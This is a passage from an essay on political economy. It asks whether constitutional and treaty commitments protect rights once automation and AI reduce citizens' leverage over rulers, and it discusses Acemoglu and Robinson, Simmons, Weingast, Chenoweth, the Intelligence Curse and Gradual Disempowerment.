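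Women's suffrage does not fit this view. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they never threatened a revolution, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute their success mostly to changing attitudes. They add that enfranchising women did little to redistribute money from rich to poor, so the elite had less to lose. In the inequality, G was small enough for scruples to matter. This exception covers half the adult population, and it suggests that I is not always close to zero.

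The model also leaves out some of the ruler's options. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that the threat of revolution comes from outside the model and that the elite cannot buy off part of the poor. A ruler who could identify the organisers early and pay or arrest them might never have to choose between making a promise nobody believes and granting a vote that costs 100.

Elites can also resist democracy by force, as Acemoglu and Robinson discuss. White governments in South Africa held it off for decades by repressing its supporters. But repression destroys lives and property, can bring sanctions, and may fail. If the elites in the example would lose 120 by repressing and 100 by conceding the vote, they will prefer to concede. If better surveillance and obedient weapons reduce the loss from repression to 60, they will repress instead, even though the citizens are just as angry and just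 as likely to rise up.

### If the threat never returns

Now suppose revolt will never again be possible, so p is zero. The last time citizens could revolt, a promise of future payments would add nothing to the 10 they receive that year. If they knew it was their last chance, they would have to demand lasting power then. Afterward, the elites need not make any new concession.

This matters most for people who do not yet have democracy. People who already have it need to know whether elites could take it back. The 2000 model assumes that they cannot, although it mentions in a footnote that coups happen. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2001) drops this assumption. Because democracy redistributes income, elites have a reason to overthrow it, and very unequal countries may switch repeatedly between democracy and elite rule. An existing democracy is safe only while a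 coup would cost elites more than they would save by ending redistribution.

In the same example, democracy costs the elites 10 a year, or 100 in all. After a coup, they would pay nothing in the first year. If revolt were possible in half of the later years, they would still pay 45, so the coup would save them 55. If revolt were never possible again, the coup would save them the full 100, almost twice as much.

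A coup would probably become easier at the same time. Acemoglu and Robinson give two main reasons why democracy is hard to overturn. People build parties, unions and other organisations under it and will fight to keep them, and the majority may gain more control over the army. Both depend on people being able to withhold their cooperation. Strikes would give unions little power if machines did their members' jobs, and sympathy among soldiers would not protect the majority if drones replaced them. Foreign sanctions or quarrels inside the elite might still deter a coup, but neither is a form of popular leverage.

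All this concerns money and votes. Elites clearly save money when they stop paying a pension, but it is much less obvious what they gain by abolishing the protection against torture.

### The same argument applied to AI

Several writers have argued that AI could make p zero and also remove the need for people's work. The computer scientist Andrew Ng gives a short version of this argument in his letter *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. He fears that if AI becomes better and cheaper than many people at most of their work, the result could be "a dimming of human rights". He compares this to countries where a ruler can pay foreign contractors to pump oil and use the proceeds to hire security forces.

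Drago and Laine (2025) develop the comparison at length in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and other large organisations, look after ordinary people for two reasons. People produce a return, through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful keep their power, through votes or the threat of revolt. The intelligence curse is that these actors lose their incentive to invest in people once AI can do people's work.

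Drago and Laine use the example of a schoolteacher to explain how they think this would happen. They argue that parents' demand for human teachers, often cited as a reason teaching is safe from automation, won't protect those jobs if nobody has an incentive to fund the school. The state funds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI companies instead, the state would lose that reason to fund them. This would be a big change, since corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

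They expect the effect of AI to be stronger than that of oil. Oil runs out, which gives a sensible ruler some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people in its army and its offices. AI might replace people in those jobs too. They also put little faith in revolt. A frightened autocrat may buy people off but can return to repression later, so again his promises aren't credible. And a state with advanced AI might detect nearly every serious threat before it grew.

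*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It distinguishes two ways in which people keep the economy, culture and the state working in their interest. They do so explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because these systems need people to run them. For example, a government cannot antagonise its police and soldiers too much, or the families they come from, and a clerk can interpret a harsh rule generously. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because it has always been present.

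The two works differ mainly in who does the damage. In *The Intelligence Curse*, powerful people and organisations respond to their incentives. A finance minister sees that spending on schools no longer brings a return and cuts the budget. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the damage can happen without anyone intending it. A tax office automates because it is cheaper, the police buy prediction software because it reduces crime, and judges rely on AI because the statutes have become too complicated. Each decision is defensible and may even improve the service. After enough of them, the government can function without its citizens and has less to lose by rolling back civil liberties. The works overlap, since Drago and Laine also describe competition that pushes states in this direction, and Kulveit and colleagues also describe states that come to serve only themselves.

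This difference affects what a rights commitment could do. If a minister closes the schools, a court or an electorate can hold the minister responsible for that decision. Gradual drift may contain no single act that a treaty forbids. Torture under the UN convention, for instance, has to involve a public official. A ruler with strong scruples would also help more against the intelligence curse than against drift, because under drift competitors may overtake any state that insists on keeping people involved.

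Neither work offers direct evidence of how an automated state behaves, since none has existed. Both rely on a comparison with oil states and the claim that incentives eventually prevail. Drago and Laine say that the pull of incentives is not absolute, and that governments and cultures have a great deal of inertia. They also list moral and political change since the Enlightenment among the reasons states came to care more about people. The history of women's suffrage is a reason to take this explanation seriously.

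### Would a ruler with nothing to fear bother to repress?

Repression costs money even when machines do it, and a ruler who no longer fears the public gains less from repression, so G may fall along with M. Selectorate theory partly supports this objection. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predicted that non-labour income would affect freedoms and a country's level of democracy only if the ruler faced a credible threat of revolt.

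The objection is right about part of G. In the earlier example, M is 6, A is 3, E and I are 1 each, and G is 10. Suppose that 6 of the 10 points of G come from the fear of revolt and 4 come from other motives. If the people lose all power to revolt, the ruler loses a motive as well as a restraint, so G falls to 4 and M falls to 0. The left side is then 0 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and the right survives. If machines then replace the police and soldiers, the ruler loses another restraint but no motive, so A falls to 0 while G stays at 4. The left side drops to 2, and the right fails.

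The people may also be harmless only because the ruler represses them. Governments practise preventive repression, using surveillance, censorship and arrests to stop opposition before it organises. A ruler who gave this up might soon face opposition again, so repression can still benefit the ruler when nobody is protesting. The state that Drago and Laine describe, which spots nearly every threat early, would have to keep watching everybody. Privacy, speech and assembly would be in more danger there than the objection implies.

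The order of events also matters, because a government might draw most of its revenue from AI companies years before it could manage without human soldiers. During those years, its income would not depend on people's freedom, but its population could still revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect rulers to cut freedoms when both conditions hold. The objection may therefore hold for a fully automated state but not during the transition to one.

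Finally, a ruler who has nothing to fear from the public may still fear colleagues. Six days after becoming president of Iraq on 16 July 1979, Saddam Hussein summoned the country's leading officials, announced a plot that was probably fictional, and read out the names of 68 supposed conspirators. Guards led them out, and the regime executed 22 of them. A ruler who depended on a few commanders and engineers would have similar reasons to fear them.

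### Neglect and abuse

Powerful actors who no longer need people have a reason to stop spending money on them, but not obviously a reason to hurt them. Neglect means withholding what people depend on, such as schools, clinics and an income, while abuse means killing, torturing or imprisoning them. A government saves a teacher's salary by closing a school, but it saves nothing by torturing farmers. The argument in *The Intelligence Curse* mostly concerns neglect and gives much less reason to expect torture. Ng mentions both education and mistreatment by the authorities, but the letter's argument about incentives also explains neglect of education better than mistreatment.

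Sometimes need causes abuse. Plantation owners needed slaves and whipped them to make them work. Acemoglu and Robinson note that slavery and similar systems are relatively more efficient in farming than in industry, and that factory owners have to rely more on cooperation at work. So the premise that rulers respect rights because they need people must be qualified. Need protects people when they can withhold their work, or when they will do it badly unless they are reasonably free. A ruler who needs only obedient labor may treat people worse than one who does not need them at all.

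The loss of need and the loss of fear would therefore affect different rights in different ways.

| Rights | If the ruler stops needing people | If the ruler stops fearing people |
|---|---|---|
| Education, health care, a basic income | Spending on them brings in no revenue | There is no discontent worth buying off |
| Speech and assembly | Open debate no longer raises output | There is less reason to censor, unless censorship is what keeps people weak |
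| Freedom from torture and killing | Forced labour loses its purpose, but so does keeping workers fit | There are fewer dangerous opponents, but it is safer to torture them |

For social rights, the effects in both columns make neglect more likely. For torture and killing, they work in opposite directions, so the leverage view cannot predict the result without an account of what rulers want.

Even neglect is not certain, because AI might make it cheap to look after people. Drago and Laine accept that greater wealth and better technology have helped states care for their populations, and that AI would add to both. If closing a school saved 0.5 instead of 10, a ruler who valued his scruples at only 1 would keep it open. Drago and Laine answer that states compete, so a government that taxes its AI companies to support everyone may fall behind one that lets them reinvest the money. This argument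 is stronger where rival states are closely matched than where one has a comfortable lead.

Neglect can also lead to abuse. People without an income may protest, and a government that refuses to feed them may use force to stop the protests. Preventing abuse also costs money. If a government stopped funding the police training and investigations that the torture convention requires, its police might torture more people, even if no one ordered them to.

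A generous state can also become dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lived on government payments, they would lose their economic influence over the state and the state would gain influence over them. Officials could silence a critic without violence by stopping the payments. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. In that case, a ruler could benefit from removing people who were neither useful nor threatening if they lived on land wanted for another use, such as a power station.

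## The view that commitments work by helping people organise

People who have leverage over a ruler do not always use it. They may not think of their treatment as a wrong that anyone could put right, or each may expect to protest alone. A written promise could help with both problems. On this view, commitments work through domestic mobilization, meaning organised pressure on a government from inside the country through protest, lawsuits, campaigns, strikes or elections. The view holds that a treaty raises M, the ruler's loss from popular resistance, by helping people use the leverage they already have.

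Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, gives the fullest account of how this might happen. She agrees with sceptics that other governments rarely enforce rights treaties. When they attach rights conditions to trade, they tend to choose small partners. In 2000, the 125 countries whose preferential trade agreements contained such conditions had an average GDP of about $102 billion, compared with $469 billion for the 44 countries whose agreements did not. She therefore looks for enforcement inside the country, among the people affected by what the government does.

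### How a treaty can change politics at home

A treaty can force a government to decide on an issue it had been ignoring. Ministers may dislike the use of child soldiers for years without finding time to legislate. Once a protocol against it is open for ratification, they have to take a position, and silence begins to look like opposition. Simmons expects this to matter mostly in democracies that already sympathise with the treaty, and to change statutes more than practice. The effect is also hard to test by comparing systems of government. Presidents gain more from being able to put a treaty before a reluctant legislature, but parliamentary governments can pass the resulting laws more easily, so she accepts that the overall effect could be larger in either system.

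Treaties also give people grounds to sue. In the Netherlands, a statute that conflicts with a treaty is void. Many post-communist constitutions, including Georgia's, make treaties part of domestic law, so a demonstrator beaten by police in Tbilisi could in principle rely on the torture convention in a local court. That helps only if the judges are reasonably independent. In many common-law countries, people can rely on a treaty in court only after the legislature passes a law putting it into effect.

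Even a partial victory in court can make abuse more awkward. In Simmons's account, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that "moderate physical pressure" during interrogations broke the country's obligations under the torture convention, but left parliament free to authorise it by law. To authorise it, legislators who had been able to ignore the practice would have to vote for it in public. The sociologist Stanley Cohen said such a law would make Israel "the only country in the world to legislate torture".

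Scholars disagree about how much lawsuits achieve. Gerald Rosenberg argued that they contributed little to the American civil rights movement, which was already succeeding. Robert Glennon thought a court victory gave the Montgomery bus boycott a "shot of adrenaline". Simmons leans towards Glennon and adds that even a lost case can bring useful publicity. A lawsuit also needs far fewer people than a mass protest. But courts have few means of making a determined government obey, so she values litigation largely for the movement it can help build.

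Mobilisation is the most important of her three mechanisms. People are more likely to organise when they care more about a right and have a better chance of winning it, and she argues that a treaty can increase both. A treaty can lead people to see a misfortune as a violation of their rights. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied indigenous women in Hong Kong who were struggling to claim property. They had more success once activists presented the problem as a breach of the UN women's treaty than they had when others could dismiss it as a family squabble.

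Ratification may raise the chance of winning by creating allies. Legislators who voted for a treaty will find it awkward to deny that the right matters. Lawyers may take an interest, opposition politicians may want to embarrass the government, and exporters may worry about the country's reputation abroad. In India, the National Commission for Women used the government's 1993 ratification of the women's treaty to press for particular programmes. Simmons thinks an explicit public promise is better for this purpose than a general international norm, because people can compare the government's conduct with what it promised.

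Simmons (2012) argues in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* that most governments that ratify treaties mean to comply, while a few expect to be gone before ratification causes them trouble and others misjudge what will follow. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the torture convention without foreseeing that later governments would use it against him. Simmons doubts Hollyer and Rosendorff's suggestion that dictators ratify to advertise their toughness, since even the most brutal governments nearly always deny that they torture.

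### Why the effect should peak between autocracy and democracy

Simmons puts the decision to mobilise into a simple formula:

expected value of mobilising = value of the right × chance of winning it

People value additional rights most in a harsh dictatorship, where they have few, and least in a stable democracy, where one more guarantee adds little. Organising is least likely to succeed in the dictatorship and most likely to succeed in the democracy. A treaty raises the value people put on rights most under a dictatorship, where the idea of having them is newest, and raises the chance of success most where courts and legislatures already work. The figures below are invented.

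| Type of country | Value of the right, before and after the treaty | Chance of winning, before and after | Expected value, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable autocracy | 10, then 12 | 0.02, then 0.02 | 0.20, then 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Partial or transitional democracy | 6, then 7 | 0.40, then 0.50 | 2.40, then 3.50 | 1.10 |
| Stable democracy | 1, then 1 | 0.80, then 0.95 | 0.80, then 0.95 | 0.15 |

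In the middle row people have both a motive and some means, so the treaty has a much larger effect there. In the autocracy it hardly matters how inspiring the treaty is. Even if it doubled the value of the right to 20, the expected value would rise only to 0.40.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a treaty barely changes the odds under a dictator. If it raised the chance of winning from 0.02 to 0.12, the expected value in the autocracy would be 12 × 0.12 = 1.44, a gain of 1.24, and the peak would move there. Simmons assumes otherwise because most of the ways in which she thinks a treaty improves the odds need a legislature or a court with some independence, which a stable dictatorship lacks. She mentions one exception, which the political scientist Kevin O'Brien calls "rightful resistance", in which people hold officials to the officials' own rules and exploit divisions among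 them. This can work without honest courts, but only where some officials are willing to listen.

### What Simmons found

Simmons combined statistical comparisons of countries with detailed case studies. Besides physical abuse, her measures covered fair trials, religious freedom, the death penalty, the ratio of girls to boys in primary school, women's share of public jobs, child labour and immunisation. For torture she used Hathaway's five-point scale. According to Chilton and Posner's summary, she examined thirteen agreements and found that seven were associated with better practices, largely in transitional countries. Simmons counts a country as transitional if it was neither a stable democracy nor a stable autocracy throughout the period after the Second World War.

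As expected, torture scores improved after ratification mainly in the transitional group. Regional treaties against torture showed a similar but weaker pattern. In stable autocracies, ratifying made little visible difference. Simmons notes that between 1985 and 1996, the average torture scores of those that had ratified the UN convention and those that had not were only about 0.4 of a point apart. The gains were modest even in the transitional group, and she does not present treaties as the main influence on rights. She expects democracy, peace and economic development to improve rights a great deal on their own.

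Simmons's definition of a transitional country makes selection effects hard to rule out. A dictatorship that became a democracy in 1990 falls into this group because it changed, and that change might explain any later fall in torture. Statistical controls for democracy help, but a new government's wish to break with the past is hard to control for. This makes her case studies important. She traced campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel, and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia, to see whether people had used the treaties. They had, which makes the theory more believable, but four countries cannot establish how often this happens.

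She later tested one step in the argument directly. Surveys in the United States and Colombia between 2005 and 2011 asked whether the country should follow rules limiting the psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. Half the respondents, chosen at random, also read that the torture convention outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified it. In the United States, 67 percent of those who read this said yes, compared with 56 percent of those who did not. In Colombia, the figures were 50 and 37 percent.

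Random assignment removes the selection effects that complicate comparisons between countries. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* cites the obstacles to using ordinary data as a reason scholars have turned to experiments. But Simmons surveyed students, academics and people at international relations conferences, who may care unusually much about treaties. Her extra sentence also mentioned both the international ban and the government's promise, so some respondents may have reacted to the ban rather than to the promise. And respondents could tick "yes" without the risk of losing a job or worse that may come with joining a protest.

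### Posner's objections

Eric Posner, among the most persistent critics of this work, complained that Simmons had tested only "a handful" of treaty provisions. He also suspected that the selection was biased. Researchers study provisions whose results they can measure, and governments may be more likely to comply with those provisions because outsiders can check whether they do. If so, the successes in her book are weak evidence about the effects of the many vaguer promises in the same treaties.

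Simmons replied that this was an argument for more research, and that Posner relied too much on suppositions. Posner's suspicion is reasonable for something as public as school enrolment, where a government may improve the figure it expects others to check. It fits torture less well, because torturers hide what they do, although a government could still switch to methods that leave no marks. The suspicion also partly supports Simmons's theory, because if governments keep the promises that people can check, then somebody's ability to check and complain is affecting them.

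Posner also objects that rights treaties are vague and that the committees overseeing them cannot enforce them. In OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?*, Simmons answered that constitutions are vague too, and asked what he was comparing treaties with. Her reply is fair to someone who wants to abandon treaties, but it does not show that treaties work or rule out the possibility, raised by Chilton and Posner, that rights were improving anyway.

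Simmons accepts that governments might ratify treaties instead of making real improvements, as Hathaway feared, and that researchers should weigh this. Her evidence suggests that treaties have some benefits, but it does not show whether a campaigner with limited funds should spend them on a ratification drive or on a clinic.

### Do treaties help people under the harshest rulers?

Further evidence suggests that treaties need an active society to improve rights. Neumayer (2005), in *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?*, found that the effect of ratification usually varied between countries. Improvement was more likely the more democratic a country was, or the more international non-governmental organisations its citizens took part in. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, ratification had no effect or was sometimes associated with more violations.

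Neumayer's result goes further than Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's finding about such organisations because it concerns whether a treaty does more where the organisations are strong, as the mobilization view predicts. However, governments that tolerate these organisations may still be milder to begin with.

In *Contentious Compliance* (2019), Courtenay Conrad and Emily Hencken Ritter reach almost the opposite conclusion about dictators. They argue that treaties most restrain leaders who hold power securely, have a lot to lose and face weak courts. A leader who expects to rule for decades and profits personally from the country's oil loses a great deal if protesters start to win, and so has more reason to repress them than a president who expects to leave office next year.

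A treaty adds a small chance that repression will have legal consequences. This changes little where the courts already punish abuse. Suppose the treaty adds five percentage points. A ruler's risk of facing consequences might rise from 60 to 65 percent in a country with good courts, and from 1 to 6 percent in a country with bad ones. The second ruler may notice the difference, and so may people thinking of protesting, who would then expect less violence and be more willing to go out into the streets.

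Entman (2019) summarises Conrad and Ritter's findings in *Human rights treaties benefit the world's most oppressed*. They used 25 years of data from more than 140 countries to estimate how each country would have behaved with and without a treaty. Countries that would have been the most repressive repressed less than expected after joining a treaty, and treaties were also associated with more protest.

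A country that represses less than expected could still repress a great deal, and a study that simply compared its record with those of other countries might find no benefit. The studies also divide countries differently, with Simmons and Neumayer looking at how democratic a country is, and Conrad and Ritter at how secure its leader is and how well its courts work. So the findings conflict less than they first appear to. The weakness of Conrad and Ritter's estimate is that it depends on how well their model predicts what the same dictatorship would have done without its treaty.

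Their theory also implies that protesters who trust a treaty too much could end up worse off. A treaty that brings more people into the streets raises M, but it may also raise G, because a frightened ruler has more to gain from crushing them. The rulers in this theory still fear losing ground to protesters, so the findings provide little evidence about a ruler for whom protest has stopped mattering.

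### How a constitution tells people when to resist

Constitutions may also help people organise when nobody wants to be the first to resist. This reluctance can stop even citizens who know and value their rights from resisting. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, modelled this as a problem of coordination between groups.

Suppose there are two groups, and the ruler plans to seize 6 from the first. A group that resists loses 1 by doing so. If both resist, the ruler backs down or falls. If only one resists, it loses 1 and the ruler still takes the 6. The second group loses nothing from the seizure, so it has no immediate reason to help. The first group knows this, so it gives in. The ruler can later do the same to the second group.

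The second group may act differently if helping now means it will receive help later. It gives up 1 today by helping. If it becomes the next target, it will give up 1 again to resist jointly but keep 6 that it would otherwise lose, a net gain of 5. Helping is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being the next target is more than one in five, ignoring the delay. Once the ruler expects both groups to resist, the ruler has no reason to try to seize anything, so neither group has to resist.

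The groups still need to agree on what to resist. One may see a new tax as theft while the other sees it as a fair contribution. A constitution can settle this by setting a limit in advance, such as no tax without a vote in parliament. Madison hoped a bill of rights would give this kind of signal. When the ruler exceeds the limit, people resist because they expect others to resist too.

Weingast's main example is England in the 1680s. Charles II and James II rewrote town charters to shut their Whig opponents out of Parliament, and many Tories went along with it. When James turned against the Tories as well, the two parties united against him, and he lost the throne in 1688. The settlement that followed listed things a king must not do, such as suspending laws without Parliament's consent, so both parties could recognise the next offence.

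The example persuasively shows why agreement helped, but England's elites also had money, local offices and armed men, and a Dutch army had landed to support them. Like Madison's charter, a constitution that coordinates people cannot make up for a lack of strength. In the numerical example, if the ruler could defeat both groups at once, the second group would lose 1 by resisting and gain nothing. Everyone could still use the constitution to recognise when the ruler had exceeded its limits, but they would have good reason not to resist.

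### Rights with an organisation behind them

If constitutional rights work by helping people coordinate, they should work better for people who already meet, collect dues and have leaders. Chilton and Versteeg (2020) found roughly this pattern in *How Constitutional Rights Matter*. They used worldwide statistics, case studies and survey experiments to compare rights that people exercise through organisations with rights they exercise mostly as individuals. Constitutional rights to form unions and political parties, and to practise a religion, were associated with better protection in practice, while rights to free speech and freedom from torture generally were not.

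A union that loses its right to organise has members who know one another, a fund to pay lawyers and an obvious reason to fight. A person in a police cell values the ban on torture at least as much as a worker values a union, but has no such organisation to defend it. Other citizens may sympathise, but each can hope that someone else will take the risk.

This does not fit easily with Simmons's finding that the torture convention helped in transitional countries. A treaty may attract lawyers and campaigners who act for prisoners, while a constitutional clause often does not. Or the gains may have come from democratization. Research by Simmons, Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg offers some support for the first explanation. They found that a right was more likely to be upheld when both a treaty and the constitution contained it, since people then had more places to bring a challenge. But the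 evidence on torture in particular is still thin.

Chilton and Versteeg's finding also has a selection problem. Strong unions may be able both to get their rights into the constitution and to keep them because they are strong, in which case the clause might add little. Someone who holds that only leverage matters would expect exactly this pattern. Chilton and Versteeg themselves describe even rights with strong organisations behind them as speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it. Russia's constitution guarantees religious freedom, and the Jehovah's Witnesses had a national organisation there, but the Supreme Court banned the organisation in 2017.

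The organisations also draw on different kinds of power. A union's strikes lose their force once employers no longer need its members, but a church may still be able to fill a public square even if all its members are retired. If a government came to rely less on workers, unions would therefore weaken first, and churches perhaps much later.

### What gives mobilization its force

A large crowd can force a ruler to act only through what its members can stop doing and through its effect on those who carry out the ruler's orders. The best-known evidence comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

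Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of people who take part. Far more people can join a boycott or a strike than an armed insurgency. A large and varied movement can do more economic damage and is more likely to include friends and relatives of the police. Soldiers facing a peaceful crowd don't have to defend themselves as they would against gunmen, so they have to decide whether to shoot. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected.

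In August 2024, after weeks of student-led protest and hundreds of deaths, Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, was still in power. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Reuters, 2024) reports that the army chief then told his generals that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. She fled the next day. In the inequality, the protest (M) was decisive because it raised A, the loss from agents refusing orders.

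Success of this kind has become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent did after 2010. Early data for the 2020s, reported in Fisher's *New York Times* article *Even as Iranians Rise Up, Protests Worldwide Are Failing at Record Rates* (2022), suggested a further fall to about one in six. The longer decline is stronger evidence than this last figure, which could easily change because it covers only a few years, including a pandemic.

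Smaller campaigns seem to be part of the explanation. By Chenoweth's count, the average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3 percent after 2010. Organisers may also rely too much on street marches, which are easy to call on social media, and too little on strikes and the patient work of building organisations. Governments have also learned to put more effort into dividing movements and watching their leaders, increasingly with the help of AI. Violent campaigns did even worse after 2010, succeeding about 8 percent of the time, so rulers seem to have become harder to remove by either method.

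These figures concern attempts to bring down governments, while most rights campaigns ask for much less. A government may well drop a policy under pressure from a movement that could never overthrow it. But the same two sources of force apply in smaller disputes, because officials give way when refusing would disrupt something they need or when they doubt their own staff will carry out an order.

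### When there is little pressure to multiply

If a commitment works by making popular pressure more effective, its benefit depends on how much pressure there is. In the earlier example, M was 6, and the commitment supplied 2 of those points. Pressure would have been 4 without it, so the commitment raised it by half. Now suppose that pressure without the commitment falls to 0.4, because strikes no longer hurt the ruler and protests rarely grow. The commitment still raises it by half, to 0.6, but this adds only 0.2 instead of 2. With the other figures unchanged, the left side of the inequality is 5.6, far below the 10 it needs to reach.

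Simmons's own formula has the same property, because it multiplies how much people value their rights by their chance of success. A treaty can make people in a dictatorship care much more about their rights, but if their chance of success is tiny, the result is still tiny. The main reason to doubt this is Conrad and Ritter's work, which suggests that a treaty can raise the chance of success where it is lowest. Even there, the treaty works only if someone brings a case or joins a protest and the ruler cares when they do.

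The benefit may end suddenly, rather than shrink gradually, as people lose leverage. In Weingast's model, a constitution works as long as all the groups together can defeat the ruler, even by a narrow margin. It may matter more as that margin narrows, because the groups can then win only if nearly everyone takes part. Once they can no longer win together, it stops working. People's leverage could therefore decline for years while their constitution seemed to protect them as well as ever, until a small further decline removed the protection.

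## The view that commitments can bind without popular pressure

Some scholars think that judges, other governments and the consciences of its own officials can hold a government to its promises even when the public no longer can. In the inequality M + A + E + I ≥ G, their argument mainly concerns E, the penalties from abroad or from courts, and I, the ruler's own scruples. It works only if E and I are fairly large together. In the earlier example, after machines had halved M and A, the sum of E and I had to rise from 2 to 5.5 to save the right.

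Judges and foreign ministers may also be passing on pressure that began with the public. If a government obeys its courts only because voters would punish it for ignoring them, E will fall along with M. So the link between good courts and less torture doesn't show that courts can constrain a government without popular pressure, unless we also know why the government obeys them.

### How a promise becomes a habit

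King Hassan II of Morocco denied for years that there was a secret prison at Tazmamart, where his government had sent 58 soldiers in 1973 after two failed coups. About half of them died. He released the survivors in 1991, after prisoners had smuggled out letters, a critical book published in Paris had embarrassed him, and foreign governments had begun to ask questions. Popular protest had not forced him to do so. Morocco ratified the torture convention in 1993.

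*The Power of Human Rights* (1999), edited by the political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, examines how governments come to accept rights they once rejected, and covers eleven countries, including Morocco. The editors proposed that this change tends to pass through five stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Repression | The government abuses opponents who are too weak to resist, and activists get word of it to groups abroad |
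| Denial | The government rejects foreign criticism as interference |
| Tactical concessions | It frees some prisoners or makes other cheap gestures, which give the opposition at home more room |
| Prescriptive status | It ratifies treaties, changes its laws and stops disputing that the rights are valid |
| Rule-consistent behaviour | Officials respect the rights as a matter of routine |

Rulers usually make concessions on rights for show. But a king who has freed prisoners to quiet his critics can't easily tell them later that prisoners are none of their business, so he has to argue about the facts instead. Risse and colleagues thought that governments could argue themselves into positions that were hard to abandon, and that officials who had grown up with the new rules might eventually follow them without thinking.

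*The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), by the same editors, accepts that many governments ratify treaties and go no further. It expects the least change from governments that outsiders cannot hurt economically and that care little about their standing abroad. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to restrain the most powerful states.

The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks described a process that requires even less conviction, which they called acculturation. *How to Influence States* (2004) distinguishes it from coercion, which changes what a government stands to gain or lose, and persuasion, which changes what its officials believe is right. Under acculturation, officials copy other governments to fit in, whether or not they have thought about the merits. A foreign ministry might recommend ratifying a treaty mainly because every neighbour has ratified it. One would expect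 governments to copy each other's formal commitments often and their treatment of prisoners much less, which is roughly what studies of ratification found. Goodman and Jinks hoped that formal commitments would sometimes lead to real changes in practice.

Women's suffrage is probably the best evidence that acculturation can deliver a right people use. Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997), studied when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. National conditions mattered less as the century went on, and international influences more. By the time most African and Asian colonies became independent, a new constitution without votes for women would have looked odd. Leverage does not easily explain this. However, the right to vote is easy to copy, and a government that rigs its elections gives up little by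 extending it. An abusive police force gives up more under a ban on torture, and it can break the ban in private.

The five stages also depend heavily on popular pressure. Concessions matter largely because they strengthen the opposition at home, which then pushes the government to the next stage. Only the last stage, when respect for rights has become routine, looks independent of leverage, and even routines need people to carry them out. The United States ratified the torture convention in 1994, but in 2002 its Justice Department approved waterboarding for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The FBI kept its agents out of the harshest interrogations, and Alberto Mora, the navy's general counsel, fought similar methods at Guantánamo from inside the Pentagon. Neither was responding to popular pressure, which counts in favour of this view. But the CIA used its own officers and contractors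 instead. A government that used software would have no staff who could object, and would meet resistance only if the developer had built the system to refuse unlawful orders.

The ruler's own scruples do not depend on the police or the public, but they stop being a constraint when the ruler leaves office. They may also be weaker in people who fought hard for power than in the officials who serve them.

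Companies can also make such promises. *The Transatlantic Relationship and the future Global Governance* builds on the five stages and counts a firm as committed once it declares that it accepts a voluntary code as obligatory. Such a declaration may restrain a company whose customers and engineers would be ashamed to see it broken. It would probably do less to restrain Papillon, which supplies Georgia's facial recognition system, when the customer is an interior ministry.

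### Why anyone would obey a court

Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, calculated that 81 percent of the states that ratified the torture convention tortured somebody in the year they ratified it. Among democracies, the figure was 78 percent. These states can hardly have been locking in a policy they meant to follow. But ratification must also have some drawback for governments, or every state would have ratified without reservations. Powell and Staton looked for that drawback in domestic courts.

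In their model, a government represses people to stop them from threatening its hold on power. It also dislikes international embarrassment, which it suffers if it refuses to ratify a treaty, or if it ratifies and a court finds that it broke the treaty. Suppose an opponent will do the government 30 units of harm if it leaves him alone, while repressing him does it 20 and embarrassment does it 15. Where courts are weak, he will not bother to sue. The government ratifies to avoid embarrassment and represses him anyway, because 20 is less than 30. Where courts are strong, he will sue, so repression does the government at least 20 + 15 = 35 units of harm, and it leaves him alone.

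If a person threatened the government with a loss of 50, it would repress him even if the courts were strong. It would also refuse to ratify, so that he had no treaty to sue under. Powell and Staton see something like this in the United States, which ratified the Convention against Torture only with reservations that tied the meaning of torture to its own constitution.

Whether victims sue depends largely on whether they expect the court to make the government pay. If going to court costs a victim 2 and winning would recover 10, he will sue only if he thinks the chance of that is greater than one in five. A weak court therefore hears few complaints, which can make its government appear to respect rights more than it does.

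To test this, Powell and Staton needed to know how effective each country's courts were, which nobody had measured directly. They used five indirect measures, including the share of a country's money that people keep in banks instead of cash, assuming that people trust banks where courts enforce contracts, and a rating of law and order that a risk consultancy sells to investors. They then estimated how likely a country was both to have ratified without reservations and to be practicing torture.

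| Measure of the courts | Ratified and tortured at all: weak courts, strong courts | Ratified and tortured at least 50 times in a year: weak courts, strong courts |
|---|---|---|
| Money kept in banks | 88%, 76% | 63%, 44% |
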